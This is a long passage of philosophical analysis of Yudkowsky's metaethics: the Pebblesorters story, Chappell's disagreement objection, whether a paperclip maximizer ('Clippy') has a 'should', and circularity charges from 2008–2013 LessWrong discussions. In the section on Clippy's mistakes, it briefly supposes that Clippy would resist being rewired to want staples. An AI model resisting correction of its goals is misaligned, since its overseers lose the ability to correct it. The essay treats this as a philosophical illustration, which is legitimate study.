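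Whales would be a better comparison for Yudkowsky. When people learned that whales were not fish, they did not conclude that whales did not exist. Which comparison fits depends on how much of what people believe about morality would remain true. On Yudkowsky's account, cruelty is still wrong, and people can still be mistaken about what is wrong and learn from arguments. By contrast, if the tooth fairy is somebody's mother, she lacks nearly everything that made her a fairy. The whale comparison seems closer, unless being binding on every rational mind is as essential to morality as magic is to fairies, as Chappell more or less believed.

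### The pebble sorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (August 2008) is a story about a species that uses a criterion without knowing what it is. The Pebblesorters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Early in their history they built heaps of 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader named Biko announced that 91 was correct, and his followers built many heaps of that size. Over a few centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect. They scattered all of these heaps, including Biko's original heap of 91 gemstones.

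Yudkowsky never states the rule in the story, but the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, so a heap of 91 (7 × 13) is incorrect. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. This was an excellent argument because 19 × 103 is 1957, which shows that 1957 is not prime, but the Pebblesorters could not have explained this. At least one reader of the post also missed the rule until another commenter mentioned it.

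Biko believed something false about which heaps are correct, and later generations discovered his mistake. The Heap Relativists among the Pebblesorters are therefore wrong to conclude from these disputes that nothing makes 91 incorrect and that opinions about heaps only follow fashion. Their warning that an artificial intelligence might decide to make heaps of 8 is more reasonable. Other Pebblesorters find that possibility absurd because they expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to see at a glance which heaps are correct.

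One commenter defended the majority, arguing that a superintelligence would easily work out that "correct" meant prime, so if the Pebblesorters programmed it to make correct heaps, it would never make one of 8. This is a good reason to think it would understand the word. But if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it could have understood the word equally well and gone on making them.

The Pebblesorters can disagree about 1957 because they all have the same rule. Suppose instead that one of the two countries counted a heap as correct if no number from 2 to 14, other than the heap's own size, divides it evenly. For heaps of two or more pebbles, the two rules give the same answer for every size below 289 (17 × 17), so nobody could have noticed the difference during the thousands of years when all the heaps were small. The rules differ on 1957, which is 19 × 103. When the war came,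 each country would have been right by its own rule, and the heaps of 19 and 103 would not have persuaded the country with the different rule. In Yudkowsky's story they did persuade the other side, which is some evidence that the two countries had the same rule.

### Chappell's objection

Chappell had raised this possibility about human beings. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, which Yudkowsky posted later in August 2008, quotes the objection, and we can set it out in steps:

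1. On Yudkowsky's account, what Bob said is true if and only if Bob's norms prohibit abortion.
2. Suppose that Bob's norms do prohibit abortion.
3. Then what Bob said is true, and Sally has no grounds for disputing it.
4. But Sally does disagree with Bob.
5. So "whatever Eliezer purports to be analysing here, it is not morality".

Horgan and Timmons had made this kind of objection to Boyd using an imaginary planet, but Chappell's example involves two people who might live on the same street, which makes it harder to say that they only seem to disagree.

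Yudkowsky's first answer was that we can't simply suppose that Bob's norms prohibit abortion, because Bob may be wrong about his own norms. He compared them to a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that follows a short table of rules. A machine with only six internal states can write more than 10^1439 ones on its tape before it stops. Anyone could read the table in a minute, but few people could guess the result. Similarly, Bob's norms are not a list of his opinions that he could read out. He has to work out what they imply, and he can go wrong in several ways:

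- He may have false beliefs about fetuses, such as that they are aware of the world outside the womb.
- He may be confused about consciousness, and have defined a person as anything belonging to "the human kind" because of this confusion.
- His religious upbringing may still affect how he weighs the arguments, even though he has come to think that it shouldn't.
- He may believe that God's word determines what is right and that God has prohibited abortion, and he might give up the general rules he drew from this if he knew more about the universe.

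The third kind of mistake is the least obvious. Bob could sincerely say that he had set his upbringing aside and that abortion still seemed wrong to him, even though his upbringing was the only reason it seemed wrong.

Even if Bob is mistaken about his own norms, Sally isn't necessarily talking about them. Yudkowsky thought it would be unrealistic to interpret her as saying that Bob's norms permit abortion. He said that people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it. So he also needed to argue that Bob and Sally share a criterion.

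### Whether humans share one criterion

His main reason for thinking so was that humans have similar minds. If three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, each of them will think of splitting it into equal thirds. He also hoped that people who now argue bitterly would agree much more if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, but he admitted they might not.

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which Bob and Sally are unusually sophisticated. Each believes that most humans would come to agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. They don't know whether their criteria are identical, but they think the criteria may be similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. So they treat it as one question and conclude that at least one of them is wrong. Bob then points out that if their criteria give different answers, they were both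 wrong to think they meant the same thing by "right", and their disagreement was only apparent.

This seems to describe most moral arguments well. People who argue about abortion usually expect that the other side could in principle be persuaded. It also explains why they keep arguing after they agree on the obvious facts, since there may be arguments that neither side has heard.

An exchange in the comments shows how this might work. One reader didn't eat steak because he thought cows might feel pain and fear death. He asked another reader whether facts about the brains of cattle could bring them to agree. The second reader said no, since he already accepted the suggested facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. Someone then asked the second reader whether he would eat Yoda, the alien from *Star Wars*. He answered that he would eat sentient creatures but not intelligent ones.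 His answer revealed part of his criterion, which the facts about cattle had not, but it didn't bring him closer to agreeing with the first reader.

Other readers doubted that humans are as similar as Yudkowsky supposed. Jadagul said that his highest goal was to be happy, and that some of his long moral conversations had ended when both people decided their premises were too different. Yudkowsky had suggested that even a psychopath shares our criterion if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about other people. One reader asked about ordinary people who would choose a pill that made them psychopaths, and another thought that many people would take it. If so, by the same test, some ordinary people would not share our criterion.

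Yudkowsky accepted that two people might really have different criteria, but he warned against assuming it. He called this an extreme position to take about another human being, and thought we should only say there is nothing to argue about when dealing with something like a paperclip maximizer. This is good advice for anyone tempted to give up on an argument too soon, but it doesn't show that humans share a criterion.

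### Agents who know everything and still differ

Chappell replied in the comments on the same post that he had stipulated that Bob was right about his own norms in this case, not that Bob could never be wrong about them. He thought that Bob and Sally could still disagree, and that denying this was a significant weakness of Yudkowsky's theory. He liked the theory's account of everyday disagreement but thought it left out part of the concept of morality, which is that moral standards apply to all fully reasonable agents.

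He also asked about a Bob who is too stubborn to respond to any argument. If Bob's norms depend on what would persuade him, and nothing would persuade him that abortion is permissible, then it seems his stubbornness can make his opinion true. Yudkowsky could say that Bob's criterion includes standards for good reasoning, and that Bob is failing to meet them. But then Yudkowsky would have to say which of Bob's dispositions belong to the criterion and which are failures to follow it. Chappell asked which facts about Bob settle this, and *The Meaning of Right* doesn't give an answer.

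When the discussion continued on LessWrong in 2011, other commenters pointed out that people can disagree on Yudkowsky's account because nobody can work out everything that their criterion implies. Chappell replied that this made room only for superficial disagreement, and that it was "an improvement in degree and not in kind". He asked about logically omniscient agents, who know everything that follows from what they know. If Bob and Sally are logically omniscient and also know all the empirical facts, neither can be wrong about what their own criterion implies. If their criteria differ, Yudkowsky has to say that they no longer disagree about abortion, while Chappell thought they still could.

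He compared "right", as Yudkowsky explained it, to the word "I". Two people who say "I am tall" and "No, I am not tall" have not contradicted each other. The comparison isn't exact, because Yudkowsky's pill case shows that what "right" refers to doesn't change when a speaker's desires change. But the comparison does apply to two speakers who have always had different criteria.

Wei Dai, another contributor to the site, asked why agents who knew everything had to disagree. Chappell gave Moore's open question argument as one reason, and thought it also counted against a criterion like Yudkowsky's. He added that many people would not count a morality as objective unless it allowed for fundamental disagreement and error. An omniscient Bob can still ask whether his deepest values are the right ones, but on Yudkowsky's account he already knows that they are right in his own sense of the word.

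The comparison with pointers doesn't help here, because Bob can write out both sides of the identity. If he could still wonder whether what his criterion approves of is right, the length of the definition wouldn't explain why. Yudkowsky can reply that Bob couldn't wonder this, and that it seems possible to us only because we can't imagine knowing so much. Chappell's intuition about omniscient agents is therefore weaker evidence than his intuition about the ordinary Bob and Sally, whose disagreement Yudkowsky can explain.

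Wei Dai was not sure that objective morality exists. He found it hard to deny that pain is bad, but he saw too few such facts to build an ethical system. We can't use them to determine exactly what counts as pain, for example, or how to weigh one person's pain against a small annoyance to many people.

Chappell's question also applies to the Pebblesorters. Suppose that the two countries with different rules learn everything about numbers and about each other. Both now know that 1957 is 19 × 103, that it fails the first rule, and that it passes the second. They might still go to war over a heap of that size, but it is hard to see what either could think the other had got wrong. Many people would not say the same about an omniscient Bob and Sally. This may be because there is a further fact about abortion and none about heaps. It may also be because we use the word "wrong" ourselves, so we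 are tempted to take a side when we describe the dispute about abortion.

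## Whether a paperclip maximizer has a "should" (2009)

In 2008 Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclip maximizers only in passing, as minds with which we would have nothing to argue about. He went further in November 2009, in a discussion of *A Less Wrong singularity article*, a post by Kaj Sotala, a regular contributor to LessWrong. Sotala proposed that readers write up Yudkowsky's arguments about artificial intelligence for the journal *Minds and Machines*. He planned to cite the thesis of Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who rejects moral realism. A commenter doubted that Yudkowsky would cite Greene with approval. Yudkowsky confirmed that he would not, and his explanation set off a long argument about whether minds unlike ours have a "should".

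### Agreeing without caring

Yudkowsky said that statements about what someone should do are true or false, but that very few possible minds care which. Most care about something else, such as which act leads to the most paperclips. A paperclip maximizer would agree with us about what should be done but do something different.

If someone asks what should happen to the steel, both the human and Clippy say it should go into ambulances. If someone asks which use leads to the most paperclips, both say the wire mill. They have the same beliefs, but the human cares about what should be done and Clippy cares about paperclips.

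Tim Tyler, another commenter, asked about alien "oughts". Yudkowsky replied that aliens have desires but no oughts, because "the criterion by which they choose is simply not that which we name morality". One example in the discussion was the Babyeaters, aliens from his story *Three Worlds Collide* who eat their babies and approve of it. Yudkowsky thought they had a view of a different subject, rather than a different view of morality. Hare's missionary trusted a grammar book that translated the islanders' word of praise as "good", and Hare thought the translation was correct. By Yudkowsky's standard, it would be a mistake to translate the Babyeaters' or Clippy's word of praise that way.

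Our word "should" still applies to Clippy. Yudkowsky wrote that Clippy should give up paperclips and become a friendly AI, meaning one whose goals are good for humans. He added that Clippy doesn't respond to moral arguments, so there was no chance of arguing it into this and he saw little point in talking about what it should do.

A commenter tested what "should" applies to by asking whether it is true that Yudkowsky should not kill babies, and whether the same is true of Babyeaters, sharks and volcanoes. One person replied that all of these sounded true, and another that each statement needed the caveat "unless to do so would advance paperclip production". A third person asked the three nearest people whether it is true that volcanoes shouldn't kill people. One said it was true, and two said it was neither true nor false.

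On Yudkowsky's account, someone might understandably call the claim about volcanoes true, because the human criterion applies to outcomes, and a dead baby is a bad outcome whatever caused it. But people mostly use "should" for someone who can consider the matter and choose. Clippy can do both, so "Clippy should give up paperclips" sounds more natural than "the volcano should stop".

### The steel table

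Yudkowsky did not set out his argument in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

1. An agent can have accurate beliefs whatever its goal is.
2. It is a matter of fact how high an act scores on the human criterion (Yudkowsky's rightness function), and also a matter of fact how many paperclips it yields.
3. So the human and Clippy can have the same accurate beliefs about both.
4. The human chooses the act with the highest score, and Clippy chooses the act that yields the most paperclips.
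5. So they can choose differently without any difference in belief.

Suppose the steel weighs 500 tonnes, an ambulance takes 2.5 tonnes, and a paperclip takes one gram. The human and Clippy could also divide the steel equally. The first hundred ambulances would go to the towns that need them most, so they would save more lives than the second hundred.

| Use of the steel | Lives saved | Paperclips made |
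|---|---|---|
| 200 ambulances | 1,200 | 0 |
| 100 ambulances, and paperclips from the rest | 800 | 250 million |
| Paperclips only | 0 | 500 million |

The human and Clippy fill in this table separately, and all their figures match. Suppose the steel makes no difference to anything else humans care about. Both then agree that the top row scores highest on the human criterion and the bottom row yields the most paperclips. The human chooses the top row, Clippy chooses the bottom one, and neither can point to an error in the other's figures.

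They can even use the table to bargain. Suppose a fight would ruin 100 tonnes of steel and each would have an even chance of winning. By fighting, Clippy could then expect 200 million paperclips, and the human could expect to save fewer than 600 lives. Both would do better with the middle row, and they could agree on it without discussing what is right.

Now suppose Clippy has misread the delivery note and thinks the steel weighs only 400 tonnes. It expects 400 million paperclips from the bottom row, while the human expects 500 million. This is a disagreement in belief, which they can settle by weighing the steel.

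Settling how much steel there is may not bring the human and Clippy closer together. Suppose that before anyone weighs the steel, the human offers to have 450 million paperclips made from scrap brass if Clippy gives up its claim to the steel. Clippy accepts because it expects the steel to make fewer than that. Both now want the steel to go into ambulances, although they disagree about how much of it there is. Then somebody weighs it, and Clippy withdraws from the deal because the steel would make more than 450 million paperclips. They now agree on all the figures, but they again want the steel used for different things.

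### What the table leaves out

The table shows that the human and Clippy can agree about what scores highest on the human criterion. Yudkowsky claimed more than this, because he said that Clippy would agree with us about what *should* be done. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs another premise:

6. "Should" refers to the human criterion.

Yudkowsky had argued for this premise in 2008, and nothing in the table supports it. If the table had another column headed "Should be done", Yudkowsky would expect both agents to tick the top row, since he thinks the new column only repeats which row scores highest. A moral realist can accept every figure in the table and say that the new column records a further fact, and that at least one of the agents may be mistaken about it. Stevenson would say that a tick in this column expresses an attitude, so Clippy's sincere tick would go in the bottom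 row. All three can accept the first five steps.

Clippy's tick also might not express the same belief as the human's. If judging that one "should" do something involves being drawn to do it, which Stevenson called magnetism, then Clippy knows only which row humans say should be chosen, as an outsider knows what a community calls holy.

Yudkowsky can reply that Clippy's belief isn't about what humans call things. If every human took the pill that makes people want to kill, Clippy would predict that they would start to call killing right, but it would also know that killing still scored low on the old criterion. This is a good reply to the comparison with holiness, but it doesn't answer Stevenson, who could say that Clippy can know the score without thinking that it should act on it. Some psychopaths say openly that what they do is immoral and that they don't care, which may seem to support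 Yudkowsky, but they might only mean that other people call it immoral.

Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, asked whether Yudkowsky believed in an objective standard, a subjective standard that people share, or a single subjective standard. Yudkowsky answered that "ought" refers to a particular function, so statements about what one ought to do are true or false, although nothing guarantees that other minds care about them. He then asked what the universe would look like if there were an objective standard, and thought that if nobody can say, "there is an objective morality" isn't even false. He compared people who want an objective standard to someone who opens a suitcase containing a million dollars and complains that they wanted an objective million dollars.

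This demand on the realist is too strong. Yudkowsky himself holds that moral facts are partly logical, like the fact that 1957 is not prime, and nobody can say what the universe would look like if 1957 were prime. A realist can at least say that if an objective standard applied to the steel, anyone who thought the bottom row was the one to choose would be mistaken, even if all their figures were correct. Yudkowsky might find this claim mysterious, but a mysterious claim can still be true or false.

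### Clippy's mistakes

Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximizer *will* maximize paperclips, and that he saw no sense in which this was good, so he had no reason to replace "will" with "should". One commenter later pointed out that we distinguish what people will do from what they should do, and asked whether we can do the same for paperclip maximizers.

But "will" is only good enough for a Clippy that never makes mistakes. Another commenter imagined a Clippy less intelligent than himself. He might predict that it would colonize Mars before it invaded Earth, but be quite sure that it would get more paperclips by invading Earth first. We need a word other than "will" for the plan that Clippy would do better to follow.

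Yudkowsky accepted that there was a gap but thought that "should" was a bad name for it. He described a slightly insane Clippy and four acts, labeled A to D, which we can illustrate with the steel:

- A is what Clippy actually does. A fault in its planning leads it to make paperclips that weigh 1.2 grams each.
- B is what it would do if it were sane but had limited time to think. It would make them weigh one gram.
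- C is what it would do with unlimited time to think about the information it already has. It would work out a design that needs only 0.9 grams.
- D is what it would do if it knew everything. It would trade the steel for a scrapyard whose owner has no idea how much metal is buried there.

He asked which of B, C and D Clippy "should" do, in a sense of the word made for Clippy. Since there was no obvious answer, he preferred to say "would-want". To say that an agent wants one thing but would-want another means that it would want the other if we corrected its beliefs or reasoning in some way. The phrase is a reminder that the result depends on which corrections we make, and that the agent may not have that desire now.

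Yudkowsky had earlier illustrated the same idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. In the 2009 terminology, Fred wants box A and would-want box B.

Yudkowsky admitted that a similar question arises for humans. A commenter replied that the question can't be a reason to deny Clippy a "should", because it would also be a reason to deny humans one. This seems correct. Humans can also ask whether they should do what seems best after an hour's thought or what they would do if they knew everything, and we don't conclude that "should" is the wrong word for humans.

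"Would-want" is also a poor translation of clippy-should, for the reason that led Yudkowsky to reject Ord's summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Clippy asks how to get more paperclips, not what it would want if it were better informed. Suppose someone plans to rewire it tonight to want staples instead. It will resist, even though it will "would-want" staples tomorrow, because a world full of staples contains few paperclips. So clippy-should seems as fixed as Yudkowsky's "should", with paperclips in place of everything humans care about.

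Yudkowsky was willing to talk about what it is *rational* for Clippy to do, by which he meant B, but he separated this completely from what Clippy should do. When someone asked whether it is always rational to do what one should, and whether one should always do what is rational, he said no to both. On his view, Clippy should not take the steel even though taking it is rational, and it should build ambulances even though that would be irrational. Railton had reached a similar position about moral requirements through different reasoning.

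### "Should" with a subscript

A commenter, RobinZ, asked whether most of the discussion was a dispute about the definition of "should". Yudkowsky agreed but thought the definition had consequences. "Should" is already tied to many other ideas, so if people extend the word to aliens and machines, they may start to expect aliens and machines to behave as if those ideas applied to them.

Several commenters answered that ordinary "should" is already relative to a standard. One gave examples from etiquette: you should tip a restaurant's owner if he serves you himself, and you should not put your elbows on the table. Another recalled Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical uses of "should". Advice to study a master's games if you want to improve at Go is hypothetical because it depends on what the listener wants, while "You should pull the baby off the rail track" is categorical.

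The human could tell Clippy that it should keep the steel dry if it wants good paperclips, and nobody would be confused. Yudkowsky could accept this, and he allowed that any use of "should" unrelated to "right" and "good" could be adapted for aliens. His claim that aliens have no oughts is therefore plausible only for the categorical use of "should".

He compared "should" with "true". If a community used "true" for whatever is recorded in the Koran, he would call those claims "recorded in the Koran" and keep "true" for what we mean by it, rather than say the community had its own kind of truth. The comparison helps if "should" is like "true", but his opponents thought "should" was more like "legal". An act can be legal in France and illegal in Spain without either country needing a different word.

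Some commenters proposed labeling "should" with the standard it refers to, as a subscript or in brackets. Armstrong suggested Should(human) for the human standard, shortened to "should" until we meet somebody else who has a Should. He would have given complicated aliens who have many values and sometimes fail to act on them their own Should, but not a paperclip maximizer, which just works out how to get more paperclips and does it. Yudkowsky's slightly insane Clippy is a problem for this proposal because it also fails to act on its goal.

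Another commenter proposed that "ought" refers to what the speaker and the intended audience would all want, because we use the word to persuade the people we are talking to. On this view, when a human tells another human that the steel ought to go into ambulances, the statement is true, because both of them would want this. The same statement made to Clippy is false, because the human and Clippy would agree only on things like keeping the steel dry. This is hard to accept, since "you ought not to kill" does not seem to become false when said to a murderer.

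These proposals are vague, but they suggest that "should" and clippy-should might share one meaning and differ in reference, as "I" does for different speakers. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt even that. A commenter suggested designing a friendly AI around a general Should and then telling it whether to serve humans or Clippies. Yudkowsky replied that you would not build the same AI for both, because human "should" may have a structure that only an AI built for humans could learn. Clippy's criterion counts one kind of object, while ours might depend, for example, on how people came to have what they have as well as on what they end up with. If so, the two criteria differ in structure as well as in what they value.

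The subscripts do have the advantage of letting us agree with Clippy without seeming to endorse what it does. A commenter on *Alienation and meta-ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that agreeing that Clippy wants to "clip" is quite different from agreeing that it is right to say it should, because moral claims express approval as well as stating something. This supports Yudkowsky's reluctance to use plain "should" for Clippy's criterion. But the commenter thought Clippy's position would seem less alien to us if it had a moral theory, since we could then reason with it, perhaps by asking whether it would want to be in pain.

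Someone in the 2009 discussion said that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, paperclip maximizers don't *care* about paperclips either, but "flarb" about them, and that caring would be as alien to them as flarbing is to us. Yudkowsky needs to avoid this conclusion, because his argument requires Clippy to have beliefs and goals in the same sense as we do. He could say that "belief" and "goal" are defined by the part they play in any mind, while "should" is defined by what humans care about. That distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that the practical role of "should" doesn't determine what it refers to, which people like Hare would deny.

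### Whether anyone can disagree with Yudkowsky

A commenter called Alicorn told Yudkowsky that she disagreed with him about what "should" means, then asked, "Are you basically declaring yourself impossible to disagree with?" She wondered whether he would have to say that she was talking past him if she sincerely used the word in her own way.

Yudkowsky answered that, by default and as a courtesy, he presumes other humans are talking about the same thing he is, especially if they come from an Enlightenment tradition. Humans share many motivations, and might share more if they knew everything and reflected perfectly. So when they seem to disagree, he assumes they are giving different answers to the same question, or to questions so similar that they should have almost the same answer. In his view, a paperclip maximizer isn't asking anything like that question. He compared arguing with it to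 arguing with natural selection, which "sentenced you to die of old age" without holding any opinion that conflicts with yours.

The comparison with natural selection exaggerates his case. Natural selection has no beliefs and makes no statements, so it can't disagree with anyone. Clippy does have beliefs, and it could disagree with us about how much the steel weighs. If we can't disagree with it about what should be done, the reason must be what its counterpart word refers to.

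His answer to Alicorn is better, though it doesn't remove her worry completely. She can disagree with him about what "should" means, because that is a question about English and there is evidence to settle it with. She can also disagree with him about what to do, if their criteria are close enough. But on his account, someone who uses "should" for a very different criterion can't contradict him about what should be done, and he can't contradict them either. So he has no special protection from criticism, but some people who think they are criticizing him would be talking about something else.

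Alicorn was not sure that she and Yudkowsky were asking the same question. She thought they had reached similar conclusions by different methods, as if one had come to a city by bicycle and the other by airship, while the Babyeaters had gone to a different city by kayak. She thought the method mattered as much as the destination, so she might be no closer to Yudkowsky than to a Babyeater. Someone replied that it would be a suspicious coincidence if two people who asked different questions kept getting similar answers. Alicorn asked whether it was also suspicious that the number of socks she was wearing equaled 6 − 4. The reply was that it wasn't, because she had chosen those two questions for having the same answer.

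She also imagined that she and Yudkowsky both think they should pull a six-year-old off the train tracks, he because it maximizes his utility function and she because the child is entitled to protection as a person. She counted these as different answers, even though the child lives either way. Yudkowsky replied that he would do it because the child is "valuable and precious and irreplaceable", and that if he had a utility function, it would describe that. He thought people's stated reasons differ more than whatever produces their answers. This fits his view that nobody can write down their own criterion, but it also makes it hard to check whether two people share one. If stated reasons are unreliable, we mostly have to judge by whether people give the same answers, and Alicorn's question about the socks shows that the same answer can come from different questions.

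The problem came up again in Yudkowsky's disagreement with Greene, when a commenter suggested that the two held the same view and only used words differently. Yudkowsky replied that he and Greene expected the same experimental results but seemed to disagree about what people should do. The commenter asked whose "should" he was using. If it was his own, it referred to one long list of specific values, and Greene could disagree with him about which actions best fit those values only if one of them had a fact wrong.

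Yudkowsky called this "a good and clever question" and tried to say what the fact was. He said that he and Greene would expect different answers if they asked a friendly AI how people should talk and think about morality in order to maximize human welfare, as most utilitarians have understood it. This turns the dispute into a disagreement in belief, and an answer would be useful to both men. But it works only because both already care about human welfare. Clippy could ask the same AI the same question and believe the answer, but it would still talk about morality in whatever way got it the steel.

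## The charge that the account is circular (2011–2013)

Yudkowsky held that Clippy can know what is right and not care. Between 2011 and 2013, people on LessWrong and elsewhere objected in several ways that accounts of this kind are circular. One objection is that the account explains moral words only by other moral words. Another is that it defines "right" as whatever we would judge right. Critics also objected that it uses our moral standard to justify that same standard, and that it assumes Clippy makes no mistake. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

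### "Moral" and "should"

Chris Hallquist's 2013 LessWrong post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* argued that some possible minds would reject any argument, even in mathematics. In the comments, one person wrote that Clippy knows what is moral and doesn't care. Another objected that "moral" roughly means "that which one should do". Someone replied that Clippy also knows what it should do, but cares only about what it "clippyshould" do. When the objector asked what "should" means, someone answered that repeated requests for definitions lead to an infinite regress.

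If "moral" means "what one should do" and "should" means "is morally required to", someone who knew neither word couldn't learn either from these definitions. Clippy's words can be defined the same way: "clippymoral" means "what one clippyshould do", and "clippyshould" means "is clippymorally required to". Someone could memorize all four definitions and still not know whether sending the steel to the ambulance factory is what one should do or what one clippyshould do. So the definitions don't settle whether "should" and "clippyshould" refer to the same thing.

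The remark about a regress is true of every word. A dictionary defines "wire" using "metal" and "metal" using other words, and eventually the definitions circle back. This does no harm, because children learn some words without definitions, for example by hearing "red" while someone holds up a tomato. So it isn't a problem that we can't keep defining "should" forever, but we still need to know what connects the word to something outside the circle.

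Another commenter replied that our moral sense tries to calculate what we would prefer people to do if we had no personal stake in the matter. This description contains neither "moral" nor "should", so it breaks the circle. It also gives different results for the human and Clippy. A human with no stake in the steel would still want the patients to reach the hospital. Clippy doesn't mind who makes or owns the paperclips, so it would want them just as much without a personal stake.

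The objector said that this was a theory of morality and not a definition, because people who understand the word can doubt it. The commenter, a programmer, answered that the definition of a function in a program is its contents. Someone else pointed out that even programmers distinguish what a sorting function does, putting a list in order, from the many procedures for doing it. Moore would have cared about this dispute, but it doesn't affect the charge of circularity. Whether we call the description a definition or a theory, we learn something about morality from it that we didn't learn from the word "should".

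What it tells us may be wrong. The discussion included the story that Plato's school defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes then plucked a chicken and brought it in. The definition wasn't circular, and the school had accepted it. People could see it was wrong only because they already knew roughly what they meant by "man".

Yudkowsky's account mostly escapes this charge, because his examples of what rightness depends on are things like whether the child lived. But in *By Which It May Be Judged* (December 2012), he illustrated what moves people to do right with a long list from Frankena, which includes "morally good dispositions or virtues" and "just distribution of goods and evils". Anyone who explained "right" with this list would have to explain "morally good" and "just" without using "right". Jackson's method could do this, since it removes all the moral words at once. Yudkowsky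 didn't attempt it, although he tried to explain "fair" without other moral words, using a rule for dividing a pie.

### Judging what one would judge

Suppose someone defines "right" as "what I would judge to be right after reflection". Replacing the "right" inside the definition with the definition itself gives "what I would judge, after reflection, to be what I would judge to be right after reflection". This still contains "right", so we can repeat the replacement forever.

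The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* says that a regress can count against a theory either because it is itself objectionable or because it reveals some other fault. An endless series is often harmless. If steel is heavy, then it is true that steel is heavy, it is true that this is true, and so on, but the first statement already gives information about steel. In the definition of "right", no step gives any information about acts, so the regress reveals that the definition never specifies what the person is supposed to be judging.

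In 2011 Will Sawin, a contributor to LessWrong, discussed a similar problem using a man named Bob and the word "water". We can fill in the case by supposing that Bob says "water" means whatever he would call water after studying it. He takes a glass of liquid to a laboratory and asks a chemist whether it is water. The chemist can find out what the liquid is made of, but this helps only if Bob's word already refers to the kind of liquid that comes out of his tap. If it refers to whatever he ends up calling water, then he would not be mistaken if his studies led him to call mercury "water".

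Wei Dai made the related point that a method for finding a digit of pi is not what "digit of pi" means. In 1873 William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places. He had made a mistake at the 528th, which nobody noticed until the 1940s. If "the 528th digit of pi" had meant "the digit that Shanks's calculation gives", his answer would have been correct by definition. Even a perfect method isn't the meaning, because two people who use different correct formulas are calculating the same number.

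Likewise, reflection can be how we find out what is right without being what "right" means. Yudkowsky agreed with this, since he denied that people are like a calculator designed to display whatever it displays. But he also included in the criterion the arguments that would sway him if he heard them. This might seem to bring the regress back, because an argument that sways a judge against long prison sentences convinces her that they are wrong. A description of the arguments that would sway her therefore seems to use the word we are trying to explain.

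A psychologist could describe the effect of the arguments without calling anything right or wrong. After hearing about luck, the judge hands down shorter sentences, objects to her colleagues' longer ones, and feels uneasy about a case from last year. But toothache might have the same effect on her, and Yudkowsky would not want her toothache in the criterion. A commenter in the 2013 discussion raised this difficulty. If our brains can make mistakes about what is moral, we can't learn what morality is just by watching what they do. We would need to know what they are supposed to be doing.

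Yudkowsky answered that the rightness function also determines what counts as an argument. This looks circular, since the arguments help to determine the function. But the judge doesn't need to know the final result before she begins. She can use her present standards to decide whether the point about luck is good. If it is, her standards change a little, and she uses the new ones on the next argument.

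People find the square root of 2 in a similar way. They start with any positive guess *x* and take the average of *x* and 2/*x* as the next guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. Using each guess to produce a better one is not circular.

We can also define the square root of 2 without mentioning the method, as the positive number whose square is 2, so we know that the guesses are getting better and not just changing. The method leads to the same number from every positive starting point. We have no such assurance about moral reflection, as Wei Dai noted in *Morality Isn't Logical* (December 2012). He thought that Yudkowsky had, at least at one point, assumed that considering moral arguments in a different order would not lead a person to entirely different conclusions.

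The order in which someone hears moral claims could plausibly affect which ones he accepts. Suppose a juror hears first that punishment is worthwhile only when it prevents crime, and then that people who do terrible things deserve to suffer. Having accepted the first claim, he dismisses the second as a wish for revenge. If he had heard them in the opposite order, he might have accepted that people should get what they deserve and dismissed prevention as irrelevant.

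Including these arguments doesn't bring back the regress, because the juror starts with views about actual people and what happens to them. But it weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with the calculator that can be wrong. When a person's present values don't settle a question, and only an argument they haven't heard would, "right" comes close to meaning whatever they would conclude after hearing it.

### A standard that approves of itself

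*By Which It May Be Judged* begins with three people who find an unclaimed pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks it is fair to take equal account of everyone's ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky sided with Yancy, then asked whether he was just getting his own way by choosing the definition.

He compared Xannon's view to the definition "Fzeem is what everyone thinks is fzeem". Some arithmetic shows when this is a problem. Suppose that Zaire sincerely thinks it fair for him to have the whole pie, and let *x* be the share that Xannon's rule would give him. Zaire's idea gives him 1, Yancy's gives him 1/3, and Xannon's gives him *x*. If taking equal account of these ideas means averaging them, then

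*x* = (1 + 1/3 + *x*) / 3

so *x* is 2/3, and the other two get a sixth each. But if all three people thought as Xannon does, the equation would be *x* = (*x* + *x* + *x*) / 3, which is true whatever *x* is. They would have no idea where to cut. Xannon's rule gives an answer only if somebody has a different idea of what is fair.

Zaire's idea isn't circular, so this is no objection to him. Yudkowsky answered Zaire that equal division helps define what the conversation is about. Mathematicians assume that two different numbers never have the same successor. A mechanical counter that sticks at 99 shows 99 after both 98 and 99, but this doesn't refute the mathematicians, because they weren't talking about such counters. In Yudkowsky's view, Zaire is likewise not talking about fairness. He added that he wouldn't mind if someone used the word "fair" for another idea.

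The same method gave him an answer to people who worry that our whole moral standard has no justification:

1. "Justified" refers to a certain standard for judging, among other things, whether to keep or change our values.
2. That standard approves of our continuing to care about life, happiness and so on.
3. What a standard approves of is a logical fact, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.
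4. So it is a fact that we are justified in continuing to care about these things.

Clippy can give a matching argument. When it considers whether to change itself, it looks not for justifications but for what Yudkowsky called "clippyflurph", and finds plenty of it for making paperclips and none for preserving life. He thought the two arguments don't conflict, because having no clippyflurph is not the same as being arbitrary, any more than the number 17 is a right triangle. We can truly call Clippy's goal arbitrary while Clippy truly calls ours "unclipperiffic".

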